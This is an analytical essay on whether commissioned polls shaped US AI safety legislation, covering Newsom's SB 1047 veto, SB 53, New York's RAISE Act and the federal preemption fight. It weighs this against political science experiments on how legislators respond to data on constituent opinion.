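These accounts deserve some caution, because people who have just lost a political fight would rather blame donors than their own strategy. The recall donations came three years before the veto. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but the Los Angeles Times reported that this covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. Newsom had also signed a law on addictive social media feeds that year, despite opposition from two technology trade groups. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress gave a more innocent reason for Newsom's attention to the industry, saying that many constituents work in it and its taxes help pay for public services.

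Still, there is better evidence that lobbying influenced the veto than that the polls did. Lobbyists on both sides reached Newsom's office, and he vetoed the bill, as the larger companies wanted. No participant describes Newsom or an aide discussing a poll. Even the supporters, who had the most to gain from claiming that their polls had worked, said the governor had disregarded the majority. In Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action called the veto evidence of a "dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action".

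Opposition from other Democrats may have mattered as much as the companies' opposition. Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and other members of Congress wrote against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it "ill informed". In his veto message, Newsom echoed Lofgren's complaint about a lack of evidence, but not the argument for leaving the subject to the federal government. Wiener noted in his response that the governor agreed California had a role to play.

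Fei-Fei Li's part in the dispute is easier to trace than any poll's. According to a passage Alexander quotes, the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both prominently cited Li's opinion article against the bill. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li first among the experts who would advise the state on AI. This shows that the people pressing Newsom used Li's argument and that Newsom valued Li's judgement, though it doesn't prove that the article caused the veto.

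Pelosi's opposition may also have reduced whatever pressure the polls put on Newsom. In the July results from the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), 66 percent of Democrats wanted him to sign the bill and only 7 percent wanted a veto. In the joint poll, however, the supporters' lead among Democrats halved once the question named Pelosi and others on each side. Newsom could reasonably expect many Democratic voters to forgive a veto that Pelosi had publicly recommended.

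Alexander reports that on the day before the veto, prediction markets put the chance of SB 1047 becoming law at 33 percent. The supporters' polls were already public, so traders seem not to have expected a two-to-one majority among voters to ensure that the bill became law.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly, where it was six short, but overrides are rare in California and the bill died.

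### The best case for influence

The polls could have helped the bill without changing anybody's mind. Some legislators may have wanted to vote yes but feared donors, local technology companies or Pelosi. They could have answered critics by citing polls that showed most Californians in favour, including most Republicans in AIPI's August survey. This effect is plausible but would be hard to detect, because the legislators would have voted as they already wished to. It would matter most for members who were close to voting no or staying away, and the Assembly passed the bill with only seven votes more than the 41 it needed.

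Polls also gave supporters something new to announce. Economic Security Project Action, for example, released its national poll on 18 September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. A national sample was a sensible choice because Newsom had presidential ambitions, though it would otherwise be a strange way to influence a governor of California. The dispute over CalChamber's poll also led to articles. By the sponsors' count, more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office that September, though it is impossible to know how many had heard about a poll.

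Newsom's veto message may reflect public opinion. In it, he agreed that the risks of AI were real and pointed to other AI laws he had approved (KQED counted 17 that year). He announced the expert group the same day. Alexander found the complaint about smaller models insincere, since hardly anybody had opposed SB 1047 for regulating too little. But if the complaint was a pretext, it was meant for people who wanted regulation, and Newsom apparently thought there were enough of them to be worth placating.

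That need not have come from polls on SB 1047. Unions, AI researchers and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry had also asked Newsom to sign the bill, and some of them would be useful allies in a later campaign. A politician could learn from any of these groups that rejecting AI safety outright would be unpopular.

Alexander was more hopeful about the long term. Supporters had learned, "partly to our own surprise", that about 65 percent of Californians and most legislators agreed with them, and Alexander expected this to bring success in a later year. One version of this argument is that Newsom could veto a popular bill once but would find a second veto harder. Newsom's record on driverless lorries is a reason to doubt this. In 2023 Newsom vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy vehicles. The Teamsters union, which also said that the vast majority of Californians were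 on its side, brought the bill back, and Newsom vetoed it again the day before vetoing SB 1047.

### California's second attempt

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, in September 2025. The bill was so different from the one he had vetoed that he could sign it without reversing his position, so his signature is only weak evidence that a second veto would have been too politically damaging.

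SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, released while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. The state can impose civil penalties on companies that break these rules.

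Wiener did not follow the polls in choosing what to keep. He left out liability for catastrophic harm but kept the public computing platform, although liability had been much more popular in AIPI's July 2024 survey. The contents make more sense as a response to the governor. After the veto, Newsom asked a working group led by Li and two other experts to study frontier models, and its final report in June 2025 recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener's release says SB 53 enacted the group's recommendations and quotes researchers and technology founders in support, but it doesn't cite a poll.

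Wiener used the same approach with legislators. He introduced SB 53 to an Assembly committee by recalling the veto of SB 1047 and what Newsom's message had said, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. This is direct evidence that the veto shaped SB 53, and there is no similar evidence for any of the polls. At most, the 2024 polls may have encouraged Wiener and the sponsors to try again. They probably needed little encouragement, since Wiener had promised on the day of the veto that "we are not going anywhere".

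### New York

Shelter found 84 percent support for New York's RAISE Act in a poll released three days before the state senate passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. This sequence is consistent with the poll having helped, but three days is very little time to change legislators' minds about a bill that was already close to a vote. In the six months between the vote and Hochul's signature, companies lobbied for changes and California enacted SB 53.

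Hochul secured changes before signing, including a cut in the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Shelter's poll could not have shown whether voters would object to the cut, because its published description of the bill omitted the size of the penalties. Polls that describe a bill mainly by its aims generally have this weakness. An official can weaken the enforcement, sign the bill and still claim to have done what the 84 percent who supported it wanted.

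A poll on New York's bill made no visible difference to the result, compared with California. Supporters of New York's RAISE Act had a poll showing a huge majority in favor, whereas nobody appears to have polled on California's SB 53 before it passed. Both governors signed a law built around transparency, with much weaker enforcement than the legislature had originally considered for frontier models. Two cases are too few to settle much, especially when one governor had the other's law to copy.

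### The federal ban on state laws

The biggest apparent success for a commissioned poll came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. About a month earlier, Common Sense Media had published its poll against the ban. It found more Republicans opposed than in favour, which was useful in the Republican-controlled Senate.

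James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, gave three reasons for removing the ban: it had no place in a budget bill, it would stop states from regulating AI without providing any federal protection instead, and "the American people hate it". Only the last reason came from the poll. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected that the ban would take away their states' powers. Senators hear from these officials regularly and have to work with them, so their opposition alone could explain much of the result.

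The lopsided vote is also weaker evidence of senators' opinions than it seems. Negotiations over a shorter ban had collapsed just beforehand, and even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it. By then, senators could have voted yes because they opposed any ban or merely because they wanted to get the budget passed. Senators who looked to polls for guidance would have found support for both sides, since TechNet had reported a large majority for a single national policy in its June survey.

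## Experiments on whether polls change what legislators do

Field experiments can test whether opinion data changes how legislators vote. Researchers send the data to randomly chosen legislators and nothing to the others, then compare the two groups' votes. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with a poll on an AI bill, and the legislative record can't show how California's legislators would have voted on SB 1047 without any polls. Experiments on other subjects have produced conflicting results.

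### A tax rebate in New Mexico

The best evidence that opinion data can change legislators' votes comes from a special session of New Mexico's legislature in summer 2008. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people about the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-off tax rebate. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were "much more likely" to vote in line with district opinion than legislators who did not get the results.

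The study measured recorded votes, which are stronger evidence than what politicians tell a researcher they would do. But it was small. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so each half had at most 56, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of up to about 18 points. Only a large effect would be detectable, and small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because overestimates are more likely to be statistically significant. On the other hand, if some members passed their results on to colleagues in the other half, the measured difference understates the real effect.

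The polling data probably did not determine whether the rebate became law. According to Vote Smart, the bill passed the House 51 to 16 and the Senate 36 to 2, so 18 House members would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

### A dashboard that few legislators opened

In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) tried something similar on a much larger scale and found no effect. They invited 2,346 state legislators to a website showing what their constituents thought about issues such as abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. Only 11 percent looked at it, and in a second experiment only 2.3 percent did. Legislators who had seen the data were no better at estimating their constituents' opinions.

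The first experiment ran from October 2017 to January 2018 in 32 states, according to an earlier account in Kalla's dissertation. Each legislator could see polling on four of eight issues, chosen at random. The researchers offered half of the legislators estimates for their own district and the other half, as a placebo, only averages for their region of the country. They sent three rounds of email invitations and also telephoned. At least two weeks after the last invitation, an academic with no visible connection to the website asked the legislators to estimate support for each policy in their district.

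Legislators who had seen district figures were wrong by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and those who had seen regional figures by 15.8 points. On issues for which legislators had seen no data, the average error was 17.9 points. Chance could easily explain these differences. The legislators' stated voting intentions matched the majority in their district 81 to 83 percent of the time in all three conditions.

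The follow-up survey reached only about 57 of the roughly 258 legislators who had opened the website, so the result leaves room for a modest benefit. By the researchers' calculation, the data could have reduced the average error by as much as 6 points, or a third. The low readership is a firmer finding, and it would matter even if polls were persuasive, since

average effect = share who see the poll × effect on those who see it.

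If a poll changed the votes of one in five legislators who read it, and 11 percent of the California Assembly's 80 members read it, fewer than two would switch. If 2.3 percent read it, the expected number would be less than one. A lobbyist who takes a poll to a legislator's office can presumably get more legislators to read it than an emailed invitation can, but few bills are close enough for two votes to matter.

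### Why the results differ

The two studies differed in almost every respect that might affect the answer. The table sets them beside the 2024 polls on SB 1047.

| | Butler and Nickerson | Kalla and Porter, first experiment | SB 1047 polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion reported | The legislator's own district | The legislator's own district, or a region as a placebo | Mostly California as a whole |
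| Subject | Spending proposals awaiting a vote | Eight familiar national issues | A technical bill awaiting a vote |
| How it arrived | Researchers sent the results | Legislators had to log in to a website | Press releases, news stories and lobbying |
| Who produced it | Academics | Academics | Mostly groups with a stake in the bill |
| What researchers measured | Recorded votes | Estimates of opinion and stated voting intentions | Nothing, since nobody ran an experiment |

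The subject is probably the most important difference. A legislator who has campaigned on abortion for ten years has a public position, a party line and donors who expect consistency, and one more poll won't change much. Few New Mexico legislators can have had such commitments on a one-off rebate. Kalla and Porter described the rebate as a low-salience issue and suggested that on more prominent issues, legislators may care more about influential constituents or their national party than about average opinion in the district.

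The studies' different measures could also explain some of the disagreement. A legislator could look at a poll, vote accordingly and forget the exact figure a few weeks later. Kalla and Porter would have recorded this as a failure to learn, while Butler and Nickerson would have recorded a changed vote.

Other experiments suggest that legislators do respond to some information. *Legislating while Learning*, a dissertation by Zelizer (2018), used field experiments to show that staff briefings, signals from colleagues and group discussion help legislators take positions. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, cite experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted. Unlike a poll response, a call shows that at least one constituent cares enough about the bill to contact the legislator.

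SB 1047 was more like the New Mexico rebate in its subject, because most legislators had no long record on frontier AI and the parties had no settled positions. But it was more like Kalla and Porter's experiments in how the data reached legislators, who had to notice the polls among everything else competing for their attention. These similarities suggest opposite answers about whether the polls changed what legislators did, and nobody has measured which matters more.

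### What politicians think voters want

Polls can correct politicians' beliefs about public opinion only if those beliefs are wrong. Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 survey responses from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, asking how much support various policies had in their districts. They compared the answers with estimates from large national surveys. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than the estimates showed, by more than 20 points on gun control, and Republicans made the largest errors.

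The politicians were not simply guessing. One can write a politician's estimate of support for a policy as

*perceived support* = *a* + *b* × *actual support*.

Broockman and Skovron found a strong positive relationship between district opinion and politicians' estimates of it, so politicians with more liberal districts generally knew that they had them. But the estimates were shifted in a conservative direction. If legislators underestimated support for a new regulation by 15 points, one whose district favoured it by 60 to 40 would put support at 45 percent. That legislator could vote no, sincerely believing that most voters didn't want the regulation, and an accurate poll might change the vote. A legislator whose district favoured it by 80 to 20 would estimate 65 percent support and vote yes even without the poll.

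One likely cause is that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group of people. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member. A 2019 study by Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found related errors among senior congressional staff. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed ideas of what constituents wanted. Staff choose whom to listen to, so this doesn't prove that the groups misled them. But it suggests that business groups such as CalChamber could affect what staff believe about public opinion through ordinary meetings, without publishing a poll.

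Surveys are an imperfect benchmark for public support, though. In Nevada, background checks for gun sales won a far smaller share of the 2016 vote than surveys had suggested. A politician who estimated support well below the survey figure would have been closer to the result. Some of what Broockman and Skovron counted as misperception may reflect politicians' experience of how support changes once opponents start campaigning.

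People who work in politics without holding office tend to make a different mistake, which is to overestimate how much the public agrees with them. In the Niskanen Center podcast interview *When elites misperceive the public*, Alexander Furnas of Northwestern University describes research that found this tendency among government officials, lobbyists and media figures. If the same is true in Sacramento, insiders who favour AI regulation may already assume that voters do too, and they would learn nothing new from a poll showing that support.

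In a 2025 survey, Californian policy insiders were more likely than voters to support restrictions on social media. From 28 July to 12 August, POLITICO and two research centres at Berkeley questioned 1,445 registered voters and 512 insiders who subscribed to POLITICO's professional news service. *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* (POLITICO, 2025) reports that 75 percent of the insiders wanted social media posts fact-checked, compared with 60 percent of voters. Removing potential hate speech had the support of 62 percent of insiders and 53 percent of voters, and blocking social media for students at school had the support of 67 and 50 percent. All three gaps are too large for the margins of error to explain. POLITICO attributed the difference partly to party, since the voters included more Republicans and independents.

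Insiders were more worried than voters about AI on only some questions. Daily Caller News Foundation's *California Voters Are Straying From Their Dem Leaders, Poll Finds* reports that in an earlier survey from the same project, in April 2025, half of voters and 58 percent of insiders thought AI was harming traditional jobs. But 34 percent of voters and only about 25 percent of insiders thought AI was likely to displace workers. Neither survey's published results compare the two groups on safety rules for frontier models. The results also cover only what insiders themselves want, so they can't be used to tell whether insiders misjudge what the public wants on AI.

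### Using a poll without following it

Legislators don't always vote the way their constituents want. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2024) compares 4,094 votes by legislators in nine states with referendum results on the same 32 laws. Legislators agreed with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes better than district opinion did. In the published version (Matsusaka 2025), they voted in line with their ideology 72 percent of the time.

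Matsusaka also found little sign that the threat of losing an election made legislators vote with their constituents. They were no more likely to do so if they had a competitive district, could run again or faced heavy media attention. This is a problem for AIPI's strategy of publicising majority support to put pressure on lawmakers. The study is observational, though, and legislators in safe districts differ from the rest in many ways.

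The match is weaker still for state policy as a whole. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion on 39 policies in each state and found that the law agreed with the majority only about half the time, though states where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it. Policy matched opinion better on more salient issues, which is discouraging for supporters of AI bills because AI has ranked low among voters' concerns.

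Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that national politicians mostly use polls to find the words that will sell a policy they have already chosen. In Kalla and Porter's first experiment, however, two-thirds of the legislators who answered the follow-up survey said that polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' preferences than to try to change them. This answer probably shouldn't be taken at face value, since so few legislators had looked at the free polling.

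The POLITICO survey offers a small example of how legislators respond to polls. Only half of voters wanted to block students from using social media at school. State senator Henry Stern, who had proposed letting school districts restrict access, kept the same view after seeing the results, citing "overwhelming evidence" that early and excessive use harms children's mental health. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was promoting a bill for mental health warning labels, which 52 percent of voters supported. Bauer-Kahan said the results reinforced "my commitment to this work", though an opponent could have called that level of support lukewarm.

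Legislators can also change the opinions that polls measure. *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, by Broockman and Butler, reports field experiments in which state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. The letters moved constituents towards the legislator's position. A legislator who expects to persuade voters has less reason to fear a poll, particularly on a bill most voters have never heard of.

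It is hard to predict when correcting a politician's beliefs will change their position. In research also covered in the Niskanen Center interview, Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial difficulties but did not change their opinions when corrected. By contrast, *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, by Druckman, Kang and colleagues, reports that legislators became less willing to support such practices once they had a more accurate view of the other party's voters. Perhaps a correction works better when the mistaken belief was the reason for the position. A legislator who opposed SB 1047 because they thought voters disliked it might respond to a poll, while one who opposed it out of concern for open-source software would have no reason to.

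### Whether it matters who paid

Legislators have good reason to discount a poll from a group with a stake in the result. AIPI says its core mission is "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI. An organisation with that mission would be reluctant to publish a poll showing the opposite.

A simple calculation shows how large the discount could be. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that most voters favour a bill or that they don't. An independent pollster would report a majority 90 percent of the time if there was one and 10 percent of the time if there wasn't. After seeing a majority in the pollster's results, the legislator should be 90 percent confident that it exists. An advocate who can choose the wording and hold back bad results might publish a majority 95 percent of the time if it was real and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't. The legislator's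 confidence should then be only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AIPI gained by writing questions with Dean Ball. Giving a critic a say in the wording makes a misleading majority less likely, so the published majority is stronger evidence of public opinion.

Whether real legislators reason this way is unknown, since no published experiment appears to have sent officials the same poll under different sponsors' names. Credibility was evidently not enough to get legislators' attention in Kalla and Porter's experiment, where most ignored the website even though it stressed that the data came from a large survey funded by the National Science Foundation and had no link to any party or interest group.

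Legislators may care more about whether they like the result than about who paid for the poll. In a 2016 study, Butler and Adam Dynes examined how politicians discount the opinions of constituents they disagree with. An opponent of SB 1047 could have dismissed AIPI's poll because of who paid for it, and dismissed an independent poll by arguing that voters didn't understand the bill. Legislators also can't discount a poll because of its sponsor unless they know who the sponsor is, and the published results of Beacon Research's poll on the RAISE Act did not name a client.

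An experiment could determine fairly cheaply whether polls change what legislators do, but it would have to cover several states. If researchers split California's 120 legislators into two groups, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 26 points or more. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference, they would need nearly 800 legislators.

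### From district results to a statewide poll

New Mexico's legislators learned what voters in their own districts thought about the proposals they were considering. A statewide poll on SB 1047 measured average opinion across California, so a member from Fresno could reasonably reply that Fresno was different. The poll resembled the regional averages that Kalla and Porter used as a placebo because they expected legislators to find them of little use.

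Measuring opinion in each district would have been expensive. Butler and Nickerson's survey had about 150 respondents in each of New Mexico's 70 House districts, which gave a margin of error of about 8 points per district. Matching that in California's 80 Assembly districts would take 12,000 interviews. AIPI's sample of 1,000 averages 12 or 13 people per district, with a margin of error of at least 28 points.

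Kalla and Porter used a cheaper method, multilevel regression and poststratification. It estimates how opinion varies with characteristics such as age, education and location, then weights those estimates by the makeup of each district's population. Advocates could apply it to a statewide poll, but with only 1,000 respondents, the estimate for each district would depend heavily on its demographics. It could easily miss something particular to the district, such as thousands of residents who work for AI companies.

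The bill's technical nature is a further obstacle. Legislators know that voters can decide without help whether to accept a tax rebate. But a legislator might respect the public's wish for safety and still think that voters can't judge whether a particular bill on testing frontier models would provide it.

The closest experiment on AI policy tested persuasion rather than polling. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, and the researchers measured engagement, such as clicks on links. The stories drew at least as much engagement as the expert information, even though the subject is technical. A memorable account of an AI accident might therefore get as much attention as a page of statistics, but clicks don't show how a legislator would vote on a bill.

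Governors are even harder to study because there are only fifty of them, and an experiment on all fifty would still have a margin of error of about 28 points. The objection about districts does not apply to them, since a statewide poll covers a governor's whole electorate. None of the experiments described here included governors, who have larger staffs than most legislators and can commission their own polls.

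Governors are also responsible for the state's finances, and some hope for higher office. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, argues that California politicians want to be tougher on AI but depend on the proceeds of AI stocks to support the state budget, and perhaps a presidential run. A poll that measures only voters' support for a bill doesn't show how they would react to a budget shortfall, and a governor has to consider both.
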